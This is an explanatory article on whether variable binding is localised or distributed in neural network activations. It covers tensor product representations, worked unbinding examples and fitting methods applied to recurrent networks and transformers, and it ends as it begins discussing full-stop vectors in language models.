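# Whether variable binding is localised or distributed in neural network activations

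## The binding problem and the ways a binding can be localised

Variable binding is the ability of a system to keep track of which item fills which position in a structure, or which attribute belongs to which object. Ordinary language depends on it, because sentences such as "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words but differ in which animal chases the other. In neural network research, the items are called fillers (here "cats", "chase" and "dogs") and the positions are called roles (subject, verb and object). A binding is the record of which filler goes with which role. Language models handle such sentences well, so the record must exist somewhere in their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Researchers describe its form in conflicting ways, partly because they mean different things by "localised" and "distributed".

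### Why a sum of concepts leaves binding out

Much work on the internals of language models starts from the linear representation hypothesis. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that a network has one vector for each concept, and that a hidden state (the vector of numbers the network holds at one layer) is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write this as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a toy example with two numbers per vector. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). Other versions give each concept a weight, but this doesn't affect the problem below.

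The hypothesis has good empirical support. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) lists linear codes that researchers have found for the state of an Othello board, the truth of a statement, sentiment, and quantities such as elevation and population. But a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If the concepts are the words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both become e(cats) + e(chase) + e(dogs), where e(·) is the vector for a word, and no later computation can distinguish them from that vector alone. The same is true of 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) call this picture a "bag of features" and give the example of a duck perched on a capybara, which has the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck.

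The failure refutes only the version of linearity in which the summed concepts are bare words. If the network instead has one vector for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object, the two sentences get different sums. Each such vector is an atomic pair feature, meaning that it represents a whole filler-role pair and has no systematic relation to the vector for any other pair.

Atomic pairs require many features, though. One set of test sentences in McCoy and colleagues' experiments has 80 nouns, each of which can be subject or object, and 16 verbs. Representing these takes 176 atomic pair features, compared with 99 vectors if the 96 words and 3 roles are represented separately. The gap is modest there, but 10,000 words in 50 syntactic positions would take 500,000 pair features, compared with 10,050 separate vectors. Zhang and McCoy call the number needed for natural language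 "hopelessly large". Atomic pairs also lose structure, since nothing in the vector for cats-as-subject helps a later layer interpret cats-as-object. The alternative is to compute the vector for each pair from a filler vector and a role vector, and the best-known rule for doing this is the tensor product representation.

### Where the problem comes from

The binding problem arose in the study of both brains and machines. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. The standard reference in neuroscience is von der Malsburg (1981), *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, which criticises conventional brain theory for having no way to express relations between active cells, such as that two of them represent parts of the same object. Von der Malsburg proposed synapses that switch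 on and off quickly, controlled by correlations in the timing of cell activity.

Greff and colleagues illustrate the binding problem with a network that has one unit each for red, green, apple and pear. A red apple next to a green pear activates all four units, but so does a green apple next to a red pear, so the active units don't show which colour belongs to which fruit. The psychologist Anne Treisman surveyed the problem for human perception in the 1990s, and the linguist Ray Jackendoff later pointed out that it is much larger in language. A simple sentence has structure in its sounds, syntax and meaning, and according to *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience*, it involves orders of magnitude more bindings than the usual visual example.

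In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the binding problem to argue against neural networks as models of thought. Their premise, systematicity, was that anyone who can understand "cats chase dogs" can also understand "dogs chase cats". A symbol system has this property automatically, because the same symbols can fill either role. They argued that a neural network could show the same pattern only by implementing a symbol system.

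In 2020, Greff and colleagues still held that existing networks could not bind information flexibly, and blamed this for their poor generalisation. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, reported a working binding mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families. There is therefore little doubt now that trained networks can bind, but it is less certain that they do so systematically. McCoy and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object.

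### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which produces one new vector per token. "Dogs jump." typically gives three vectors at each layer, one each for "Dogs", "jump" and the full stop. In the seven open models that McCoy and colleagues examined, each vector holds between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers. The activations therefore form a grid, with tokens along one side, layers along the other and a vector in every cell.

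Each layer adds to the vector at a token rather than overwriting it, and the running sum at one token position is the residual stream. The additions come from feed-forward blocks and attention heads. A feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. An attention head moves information between tokens. It assigns a weight to every token it can draw on, transforms the weighted mix of their vectors, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current token.

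In most language models, the activations at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, which restricts where a binding can be. In "cats chase dogs.", the activations at "cats" cannot reflect what the cats chase, but those at the full stop can reflect the whole sentence. Recurrent networks, an older design, often compress an entire input into one vector. When they do, the only question is how a binding is arranged within that vector, not which token holds it.

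### Probing, steering and activation patching

Most of the evidence about what these vectors contain comes from three methods. One is the probe, a classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered, but not that the network uses it. For example, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) cites earlier work on CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common vector space. In that work, a probe recovers bindings from CLIP's embeddings of images alone or captions alone, but CLIP's own comparison of images with captions does not reflect them.

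Steering means adding a vector to the hidden states to change the model's behaviour in a particular way. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of examples, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that directions found by probes can also be used.

Activation patching replaces part of the activations on one input with the corresponding part from another input to see how the output changes. Zhang and McCoy run a model on "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the right continuation is "actor". They then swap in one vector from a run in which the sentence began with "the linguist". If the model now outputs "linguist", that vector carried the information that determined the answer. The swap has this effect at the subject token in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in late layers. Because the two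 prompts differ in one word and share all their roles, the result is stronger evidence about where the filler is represented than about where the binding is.

### Five senses of "localised"

A binding can be localised in at least five ways, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

- (a) By neuron: a single coordinate of the hidden state carries the binding, or a block of coordinates that belongs to one role alone.
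- (b) By direction: one direction stands for one whole filler-role pair, however many coordinates it runs across.
- (c) By subspace: the binding depends on a small set of directions, and changes along all the other directions leave it alone.
- (d) By token: the vectors at one token position carry the binding.
- (e) By component: a few attention heads or layers write the binding or retrieve it.

Localisation by neuron is the oldest and strictest idea. In *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, Lalisse and Smolensky (2021) describe two hypotheses about the brain. Under the localist hypothesis, the patterns for agents (who acts) and patients (who is acted on) occupy disjoint sets of units, while under the distributed hypothesis these sets overlap. An earlier brain-imaging study by Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene had found two neighbouring regions, one informative about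 agents and the other about patients, and had compared them to the data registers of a computer. Lalisse and Smolensky reanalysed the scans of its 25 subjects with a model that included both roles at once, and concluded that the patterns overlap. The evidence is thin because the effects were generally only 1 to 2 percentage points above the 25% chance level, and the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Although this evidence concerns brains, the same distinction applies to artificial networks.

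If two roles are stored in disjoint sets of neurons, their patterns are orthogonal, meaning that their inner product is zero. Orthogonal patterns can also share neurons, so roles can be localised to separate subspaces without being localised to separate neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons records the subject along the direction (1, 1) and the object along (1, −1). The inner product is 1 − 1 = 0, so a linear readout can recover either role without interference from the other. But both neurons change whenever either role changes, so a researcher who inspects them one at a time would find the roles mixed and would have to look for directions to separate them.

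A binding can also be localised to one token but distributed across the layers and coordinates of that token's activations. Feng and Steinhardt gave models short passages saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They found that the model marks "Alice" and "France" as a pair by adding a vector, which they call a binding ID, to the activations of each. They describe the information as "highly localized", which is true or nearly true by token, although for entities they had to include the following token as well. The binding IDs also lie in a subspace, but nothing in the method confines them to a few coordinates of the full activation space. The experiment does not identify a particular layer either, because Feng and Steinhardt treat a token's activations across all layers as a single unit.

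Calling this binding "on one token" can mislead. Each tag is on one token, but the binding is the match between the tag on "Alice" and the tag on "France", so a method that looks at one token at a time could find both tags and miss the relation. Wattenberg and Viégas make this point about multi-token codes in general, where the relational information may be visible only in pairs of tokens.

Other evidence suggests that bindings are not localised to single tokens. McCoy and colleagues edited the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, so that it would respond as if a word in its input had changed or moved to another role. Each edit changes every number in a vector, so the method does not assume that information is localised to particular neurons. When they restricted the edit to the token in question, replacing a word worked almost as well as before, but moving a word to a new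 role worked much less well. They infer that a word's identity is fairly localised to its token, while structure is more spread out across tokens. This is in tension with Feng and Steinhardt's result. The difference may be due to the tasks, because representing separate facts about Alice and Bob requires less internal structure than representing an adjective's position in a sentence.

Localising a binding by component means identifying the parts of the network that process it as well as those that store it. Wattenberg and Viégas describe work by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2024) that traced a circuit in which specific attention heads move and read positional information, somewhat as a program follows a pointer to an address in memory. A few heads can do this even if the information they retrieve is spread across every coordinate of the vectors involved, so identifying the heads is not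 enough to determine how that information is encoded.

### Composition and superposition

The word "distributed" is just as ambiguous. In an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes composition, in which independent features combine to represent an object, from superposition, in which features share neurons so that a network can have more features than neurons. (Writers on the binding problem also use "superposition" in a different sense, to mean adding patterns together.) Olah sets aside a third, trivial sense, in which a code is a rotated version of one that nobody would call distributed. The two-coordinate example above is distributed in this trivial sense.

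He borrows his examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who in 1989 compared ways in which on-off neurons might represent coloured shapes. Take four colours and four shapes, which make sixteen pairs:

| Code | Neurons needed | What a neuron stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | one colour-shape pair |
| Compositional | 8 | one colour or one shape |
| Dense | 4 | nothing by itself; each pair has its own pattern |

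Olah argues that the dense code goes back to treating every pair as a unit, as the local code does, so the two are not opposite ends of a scale. In both codes, "red square" and "red circle" need have nothing in common. A code can therefore be as distributed as possible over neurons and still have no reusable part for "red".

Composition and superposition also draw on the same limited set of activation patterns. With m on-off neurons, 2ᵐ patterns are possible. If n features can combine freely, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n cannot exceed m. If the items never combine, the same neurons can represent up to 2ᵐ of them, but reading them out requires a nonlinear step. A code can mix the two when features are sparse, meaning only a few are active at once, because rare combinations leave patterns free for more features. In Thorpe's mixed code, for example, two neurons firing together mean green and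 another two mean square.

A linear probe for "red" will succeed on the local code, since it only has to add up the neurons for red circle, red square and so on. But Olah doubts that such a network has a feature for red at all. Similarly, a successful probe for "the subject is cats" is compatible with either an atomic feature for the pair or a systematic combination of "cats" and "subject".

Composition alone does not solve the binding problem either. The compositional code represents a red circle unambiguously when it is the only object. If a blue square is also present, the neurons for red, blue, circle and square all fire, just as they would for a blue circle and a red square. The local code distinguishes the two scenes because it has a neuron for each colour-shape pair, but it needs a new neuron for every new pair. To reuse features and still keep two objects apart, a code needs a further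 operation that ties each colour to its shape.

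## How one tensor formula gives both localised and distributed codes

Multiplication can supply the missing operation. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives every filler a vector f and every role a vector r, multiplies each number in f by each number in r, and adds up the resulting tables:

s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, which for two vectors is the outer product. If f has three numbers and r has two, f ⊗ r is a table of six numbers. The sum s is the tensor product representation (TPR) of the structure. As in the bag of features, addition puts several items into one vector, but the items are now filler-role pairs instead of words alone.

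Smolensky began this work as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Most neural networks of the time represented structure with registers, which are separate pools of units for each position. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at a time, each through its own pool with one unit for each letter of the alphabet. Smolensky thought registers were a poor fit for neural networks because they confine each position to its own region, even when the items have distributed codes. He wanted positions to have distributed codes too, and his formula includes registers as a special case.

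### A worked example

Take "cats chase dogs" and leave out the verb to keep the numbers small. Let the fillers be cats = (2, 1) and dogs = (1, 3), and the roles subject = (1, 2) and object = (2, 3). With one row per filler coordinate and one column per role coordinate, the tables are:

- cats ⊗ subject = [[2, 4], [1, 2]]
- dogs ⊗ object = [[2, 3], [6, 9]]
- sum = [[4, 7], [7, 11]]

For "dogs chase cats", the two products are dogs ⊗ subject = [[1, 2], [3, 6]] and cats ⊗ object = [[4, 6], [2, 3]], and their sum is [[5, 8], [5, 9]]. The order of addition still makes no difference, but the two sentences now have different terms to add. All four numbers in the sum differ between the sentences, and each combines a contribution from the subject with one from the object.

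Getting a filler back out is called unbinding. It needs an unbinding vector (or dual vector) for each role, whose inner product is 1 with its own role vector and 0 with all the others. For the subject this is (−3, 2), since −3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 1 and −3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 0. For the object it is (2, −1). Taking the inner product of each row of [[4, 7], [7, 11]] with these vectors gives:

- subject: (−12 + 14, −21 + 22) = (2, 1), which is cats
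- object: (8 − 7, 14 − 11) = (1, 3), which is dogs

The same two vectors applied to [[5, 8], [5, 9]] return dogs as the subject and cats as the object. The method works because each term f ⊗ r contributes f times the inner product of r with the unbinding vector, which is 0 for every role but one. The same method can find the role a word fills. The vector (3/5, −1/5) has an inner product of 1 with cats and 0 with dogs, and applying it down the columns of [[4, 7], [7, 11]] returns (1, 2), the subject role. If a word fills two roles, the result is the sum of both role vectors.

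Exact unbinding requires the role vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. It fails most severely when a code uses one vector for both roles. If subject and object are both (1, 2), each sentence becomes (cats + dogs) ⊗ (1, 2) = [[3, 6], [4, 8]], so the code is again a bag of features. If object is instead (2, 4), twice the subject vector, the sentences become (cats + 2 × dogs) ⊗ (1, 2) and (dogs + 2 × cats) ⊗ (1, 2). Anyone who knows the vocabulary can still tell these apart, but no linear step returns each filler exactly. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that unbinding can remain accurate in practice without linear independence.

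Unbinding is exact for any independent roles, even when they are as far from orthogonal as the subject and object vectors in the example, which are only about 7 degrees apart. But roles this close together make unbinding more sensitive to noise. If each cell of the table has an independent error of typical size e, each recovered subject number has an error of about 3.6e, because the unbinding vector (−3, 2) has length √13. With orthogonal roles of length 1, the error stays at e.

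A simpler method, which Smolensky calls self-addressing unbinding, uses the role vector itself in place of the unbinding vector. In the example, it gives (18, 29) for the subject, which is 5 × cats + 8 × dogs, so the wrong filler outweighs the right one. The relative weight of a wrong filler (here 8/5) is called the intrusion, and it is zero if the roles are orthogonal. For random role vectors of length 1 with N coordinates, Smolensky calculates an average intrusion of about √(2/(π(N − 1))), which is 0.08 when N is 100. A network can therefore have more roles than role coordinates and lose accuracy gradually, whereas a bank of registers cannot hold more items than it has registers. At N = 100, the intrusions together would equal the correct filler in size at about 13 bindings. Smolensky considers this estimate very conservative, since errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

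The formula leaves the choice of roles open. In the string "aba", the roles could be first, second and third, or each letter's role could be its neighbours, so that b has the role "between a and a". The choice matters when one vector holds several structures. With positional roles, adding the code for "ab" to the code for "cd" gives the same result as adding the code for "ad" to the code for "cb". If a letter's role is instead "just before b" or "just before d", the two sums differ.

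### The same structure in three codes

In the example, every number in the table depends on both pairs because of the vectors chosen for the fillers and roles. Suppose instead that the roles are one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, with subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Then cats ⊗ subject is [[2, 0], [1, 0]] and dogs ⊗ object is [[0, 1], [0, 3]]. Each role has its own column, which is a register containing a copy of its filler. If the fillers are one-hot too, with cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1), each pair has its own cell.

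| Code | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" | What one cell holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully distributed | [[4, 7], [7, 11]] | [[5, 8], [5, 9]] | a mixture of both pairs |
| Semi-local (one-hot roles) | [[2, 1], [1, 3]] | [[1, 2], [3, 1]] | one coordinate of one role's filler |
| Purely local (one-hot roles and fillers) | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | whether one pair is present |

Smolensky named these cases and showed that nearly all earlier neural network codes for structure were one of them. NETtalk's input, for example, was purely local. If each cell is a neuron, the purely local code localises a binding to one neuron and the semi-local code to a block of neurons, so both are localised by neuron (sense (a)). The fully distributed code does not localise a binding to one neuron or to a block.

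A linear map converts any of these codes into any other. Let R = [[1, 2], [2, 3]], the matrix whose rows are the original subject and object vectors. Multiplying the semi-local table [[2, 1], [1, 3]] by R gives the fully distributed table [[4, 7], [7, 11]]. The inverse of R is [[−3, 2], [2, −1]], and its columns are the two unbinding vectors. Unbinding both roles at once is therefore the same calculation as changing to a basis where each role has its own column, and in that basis the fully distributed code is a pair of registers.

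The fully distributed code is still localised by subspace (sense (c)). Replacing dogs with another object changes the table only along directions of the form f ⊗ object, which span two of the four dimensions. The unbinding vector for the subject still returns cats. The code is also localised by direction (sense (b)), because each pair adds one fixed table to the sum.

Single neurons can be interpretable even without one-hot vectors. If each filler coordinate stands for a feature such as "animate", and each role coordinate for a feature such as "comes before the verb", then a cell of the table stands for a combination of the two, such as "something animate comes before the verb". David Rumelhart and James McClelland's 1986 model of the English past tense had similar units, which combined a phonetic feature of one sound with features of its neighbours. Many different filler-role pairs activate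 such a unit, so it represents only part of each binding.

Smolensky notes that networks using the three codes behave the same way, with a few qualifications, only if every unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Damage also affects the codes differently. Suppose the top right neuron fails and its value drops to 0 during "cats chase dogs". In the semi-local code, the object becomes (0, 3) and the subject is intact. In the fully distributed code, the table becomes [[4, 0], [7, 11]], and unbinding returns (−12, 1) for the subject and (8, 3) for the object, both of which are wrong. In the purely local code, the neuron stands for cats as the object. Its value was already 0, so nothing changes, but the same failure during "dogs chase cats" would erase the object.

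The codes also differ in capacity. A purely local code has room for only fixed lists of fillers and roles. A semi-local code has a fixed list of roles but accepts any filler pattern. A fully distributed code has no fixed limit on fillers or roles if the network can tolerate some intrusion.

### Adding a linear transformation

For trained networks, McCoy and colleagues use an extended version of the formula, which they call a linearly-transformed TPR:

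h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

Here h is the network's hidden state, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. One reason for adding W is that the size of a basic TPR must equal the length of a filler vector times the length of a role vector. Because 127 is prime, a basic TPR could match a hidden state of 127 numbers only if either the fillers or the roles were single numbers. W removes this restriction by turning a table of any size into a vector of the required length. In their experiments on lists of letters, McCoy and colleagues used fillers and roles of 20 numbers each, and W reduced the 400 products to 64 numbers.

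The other reason is that a trained network's neurons are unlikely to line up with the cells of a researcher's table. The network might use the same code with the coordinates shuffled, rotated or stretched. McCoy and colleagues compare this to measuring height in feet instead of metres. They argue that such changes make little difference to the network, because later layers can easily undo them.

Because W can include the change of basis from the previous section, the extended formula fits a set of registers, a code with one neuron per pair and a fully mixed code equally well. A good fit is therefore evidence about directions and subspaces, but not about whether binding is localised to particular neurons. The formula also does not specify which token's vector h is, or which attention heads write to it. If W compresses the table too far, two different structures can have the same hidden state,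 and unbinding then fails even if the roles are linearly independent.

The formula describes the finished vector, not the steps that produce it. Smolensky designed a network to carry out the multiplication, with one binding unit for each combination of a filler unit and a role unit. Each binding unit multiplies its two inputs and adds the product to its running total. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the hidden states of trained networks have the structure Smolensky's network would produce, not that trained networks contain anything like it.

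### Compressed relatives

Tensor products grow quickly. If fillers and roles have 100 numbers each, a single binding has 10,000. If that structure then fills a role in a larger one, as a clause does inside a sentence, the result has a million. Vector symbolic architectures, a family of codes, avoid this growth, typically by making each binding the same size as the vectors it combines.

The best-known member is probably the holographic reduced representation, which Tony Plate introduced in 1991. It binds a filler to a role by circular convolution, which sums the cells of the outer product along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges. If the vectors have n coordinates, numbered from 0 to n − 1, then coordinate k of the result is the sum of all products fᵢrⱼ for which i + j equals k or k + n. With two coordinates, the result is (f₀r₀ + f₁r₁, f₀r₁ + f₁r₀). The table for "cats chase dogs",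 [[4, 7], [7, 11]], shrinks to (4 + 11, 7 + 7) = (15, 14), and the table for "dogs chase cats" to (14, 13). Ross Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute scheme (1998) multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate, which keeps only the main diagonal of the table. The two sentences become (4, 11) and (5, 9).

Both operations are fixed linear functions of the tensor product, so W can perform them. McCoy and colleagues report that all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of the linearly transformed TPR. A good fit therefore doesn't show which special case a network uses. McCoy and colleagues accept this because their hypothesis concerns what all the cases share, which is binding by multiplication and combination by addition.

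Compression adds noise. Two fillers with two numbers each have four unknowns in total, and the pair (15, 14) is not enough to determine them, so no method can recover arbitrary fillers exactly. A vector symbolic architecture instead recovers an approximate filler and picks the closest match from a list of known ones.

Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, describe a variant in which the source of the noise is easy to see. It represents a role by a matrix M, so that Mc₁ + c₂ stands for the item c₁ in first position and c₂ in second. Applying the inverse of M gives c₁ plus a stray vector, M⁻¹c₂. If M is a rotation and the items have equal lengths, the stray vector is as long as c₁. In two dimensions that would usually prevent c₁ from being identified, but in hundreds of dimensions the stray vector is likely to be nearly orthogonal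 to everything in the vocabulary, so c₁ is still recognisable. Each further binding adds another stray vector, and eventually the item can't be recovered.

This variant needs matrices whose columns are nearly orthogonal. Knittel and colleagues found such matrices in the attention layers of the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The result shows that the model could bind this way, but not that it does.

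### What a TPR predicts and atomic pairs do not

Because W is linear, it acts on each pair separately, so h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁) + W(f₂ ⊗ r₂) + … + b. Each pair has its own direction, W(f ⊗ r), as it would if the network used atomic pair features. If a researcher finds a direction for cats-as-subject and shows that adding it makes a model respond as if cats were the subject, they have localised the pair by direction. But this result is equally compatible with a TPR and with atomic pairs. The same ambiguity applies to any such direction in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites hidden states as sums of a few learned directions.

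Arithmetic on whole structures doesn't settle the matter either. McCoy and colleagues note that with left-to-right roles, any linearly transformed TPR must satisfy

TPR(QMZ) − TPR(QS) + TPR(VS) = TPR(VMZ)

Here Q₁ is the vector that represents Q in first position, and so on. Without b, which cancels, the left side is (Q₁ + M₂ + Z₃) − (Q₁ + S₂) + (V₁ + S₂), which equals V₁ + M₂ + Z₃. A network that combined letters non-additively could violate this equation. But the derivation makes no assumption about how Q₁ or V₁ arises, so a sum of atomic pair vectors satisfies the equation too. Smolensky had already observed that the strings ax, bx, ay and by cannot have linearly independent vectors "no matter how the bindings are represented". This is because ax and by together contain the same four pairs as bx and ay.

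The two accounts come apart when a filler appears in a new role. Add a third filler to the worked example, birds = (5, 5), which happens to equal 2 × cats + dogs. Birds ⊗ subject is [[5, 10], [5, 10]], and this equals 2 × (cats ⊗ subject) + (dogs ⊗ subject). In a TPR, the same relation must hold in every role. Someone who has seen birds only as a subject can therefore calculate birds as an object:

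2 × [[4, 6], [2, 3]] + [[2, 3], [6, 9]] = [[10, 15], [10, 15]]

This equals (5, 5) ⊗ (2, 3), and because W is linear, the relation also holds in the hidden state. With atomic pairs, the vector for birds-as-object could be anything.

The prediction depends on the filler vectors being short. Three filler vectors with two numbers each cannot be linearly independent, so at least one must be a combination of the others. With three numbers each, they could all be one-hot, and W could then assign an unrelated vector to every pair. McCoy and colleagues warn that if the filler vectors have at least as many numbers as there are fillers, and the role vectors at least as many as there are roles, the formula can reproduce any set of atomic pairs, so a perfect fit would not favour a TPR.

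Counting vectors can also exaggerate how much larger the atomic code is, because the count leaves out W. For 80 nouns in two roles, there are 160 atomic directions but only 82 filler and role vectors. A hidden state in GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 1,600 numbers, so the atomic directions contain 256,000. If each filler vector has 20 numbers and each role vector has 2, W has 1,600 × 40 = 64,000 entries and the 82 vectors add 1,604, for a total of about a quarter of the atomic figure. If each filler vector has 80 numbers, W alone has 1,600 × 160 = 256,000 entries, as many as the atomic code, and can just be the list of atomic directions. The reduction comes from fillers sharing a small number of dimensions, which multiplying fillers by roles does not guarantee.

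McCoy and colleagues checked the reasoning on two encoders they had built, whose codes they therefore knew. One was a TPR with random filler and role vectors. The other, the atomic encoder, had a separate random vector for every pair of a letter and a position. They froze both encoders, trained a decoder on each to copy lists of letters, and then fitted the TPR formula to the encoders' vectors, withholding some pairs from the fitting data. On test lists without withheld pairs, the formula worked well for both encoders, even though the atomic one had no systematic structure. On lists with withheld pairs, it still worked well for the TPR encoder but failed completely for the atomic one. Success on withheld pairs is therefore much better evidence of systematic binding than a close fit to pairs in the fitting data.

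## Fitting role-filler equations to trained networks

Researchers don't know a trained network's code in advance, so they infer it from the network's hidden states. They fit the linearly transformed TPR to those states, then check whether the network still gives the right outputs when the fitted vectors replace its own. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method, now called DISCOVER.

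Take a network that reverses lists of letters, so that QMZ becomes ZMQ. Its encoder turns the list into one hidden state, and its decoder produces the output from that hidden state alone. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network and record the encoder's hidden state for thousands of lists.
2. Choose a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about the roles the network uses. With left-to-right roles, QMZ consists of Q as first, M as second and Z as third.
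3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the recorded ones, as measured by mean squared error.
4. For new lists, calculate the formula's vector, feed it to the frozen decoder and count how often the entire output is correct.

The resulting percentage is the substitution accuracy. The decoder never trains on the formula's vectors, so it can't adapt to their peculiarities. Substitution accuracy is also more informative than squared error, which weights every direction in the hidden state equally, even though a decoder's output may depend heavily on some directions and not at all on others.

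The choice in step 2 matters most. These are the main schemes for lists, with the number of roles each needs for lists of up to six letters:

| Role scheme | Role of M in QMZC | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | third from the end | 6 |
| Bidirectional | one letter before it, two after | 21 |
| Wickelroles | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag-of-words | present | 1 |

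Wickelroles are named after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, who proposed in 1969 that people encode each item in a sequence by its neighbours. The bag-of-words scheme gives every letter the same role. It serves as a null hypothesis because a network it fits well encodes which letters are present but not their order.

### Recurrent networks and sentence encoders

The 2018 experiments used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. McCoy and colleagues trained them on lists of up to six digits. The tasks were to copy the list, reverse it, interleave it (take digits alternately from the two ends) or sort it. Each figure is the substitution accuracy, averaged over five networks:

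| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The roles that fit best depend on the task. A network that reverses a list has to output the last digit first, and it encodes each digit's position as distance from the end. Sorting doesn't require the original order, and the sorting networks seem to have discarded most of it. Recurrent networks apparently record each digit's position only if the task requires it.

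No role scheme fitted well for one design, in which the encoder and decoder each processed the list in both directions. This network copied only 83% of lists correctly, so it may not have had a reliable code. It may also have used roles that nobody tried, or a code that isn't a TPR.

The method also found little structure in four sentence encoders of the time, networks that compress a sentence into one vector for tasks such as judging sentiment. For three of them, a bag of words was a fairly good approximation, and structured roles improved on it only modestly. No scheme fitted the fourth, Skip-thought, well. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training tasks explain these results, since a model can do well on some of them while ignoring word order.

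A poor fit may mean that the researcher guessed the wrong roles. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) studied a recurrent network trained on SCAN, an artificial task of translating commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions (turn left, turn left, jump). The network got 98.47% of test commands right, but the best of six hand-made role schemes reached a substitution accuracy of only 44.00%. They then trained a second network to learn the roles and give each word in a command a weighted mix of up to 50 role vectors, which raised substitution accuracy to 94.83%. When they allowed each word only one role and fitted the formula again, accuracy was still 92.44%.

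The learned roles were interpretable. One occurred only with the word "and", and another only in commands containing "after". The last word before "after" always had the same role, and the last word of the whole command had another. These positions are useful to mark because "twice" and "thrice" appear there. Soulos and colleagues wrote a set of rules that predicted the roles exactly for 98.7% of test commands. So the network had a code close to a TPR, but its roles mixed position and command type in a way the researchers had not guessed.

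### Letter lists in four architectures

The 2026 study by McCoy and colleagues returned to hand-made roles and applied them to more kinds of network. They trained 120 networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, ten for each combination of task and architecture. There were four architectures: a multi-layer perceptron, which takes in all the letters at once; a recurrent network; a standard transformer; and a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder had access only to the vector at the first letter. Since the bottleneck transformer's encoder could use the whole list when computing each letter's vector, training could pack the list into that one vector.

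Bidirectional roles gave an average substitution accuracy above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 combinations and 0.973 in the other, the reversing bottleneck transformer. The bag-of-words scheme did badly except when McCoy and colleagues trained further networks to sort.

Bidirectional roles do not seem to win just because they give the formula more numbers to adjust, since Wickelroles did worse in every combination despite having 729 roles to the bidirectional scheme's 21. Wickelroles are at a disadvantage because a few lists, such as AABAAA and AAABAA, contain exactly the same letter-role pairs. Comparing left-to-right with right-to-left roles avoids this problem, because both schemes have six roles and identify every list, and their accuracies still often differ widely.

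The perceptron, the recurrent network and the bottleneck transformer each encode the whole list in one vector, so the fit is evidence about directions within that vector (sense (b)) but not about single neurons (sense (a)).

The standard transformer, by contrast, has one vector per letter, and McCoy and colleagues fitted each vector with a single letter-role pair. A sum of a letter vector and a position vector would fit equally well, because it is a special case of the formula and the vector contains no second letter to confuse with the first. The letter is tied to its position because both are at the same token (sense (d)). The bottleneck transformer is therefore the better test of whether transformers can bind by multiplication.

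### What a full stop contains

Language models have no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues examined the vector of the final full stop, a natural place to look for one. They did this at five layers in each of seven open models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-OSS-20b. They used lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet." and more complex sentences with passives, relative clauses or two full clauses.

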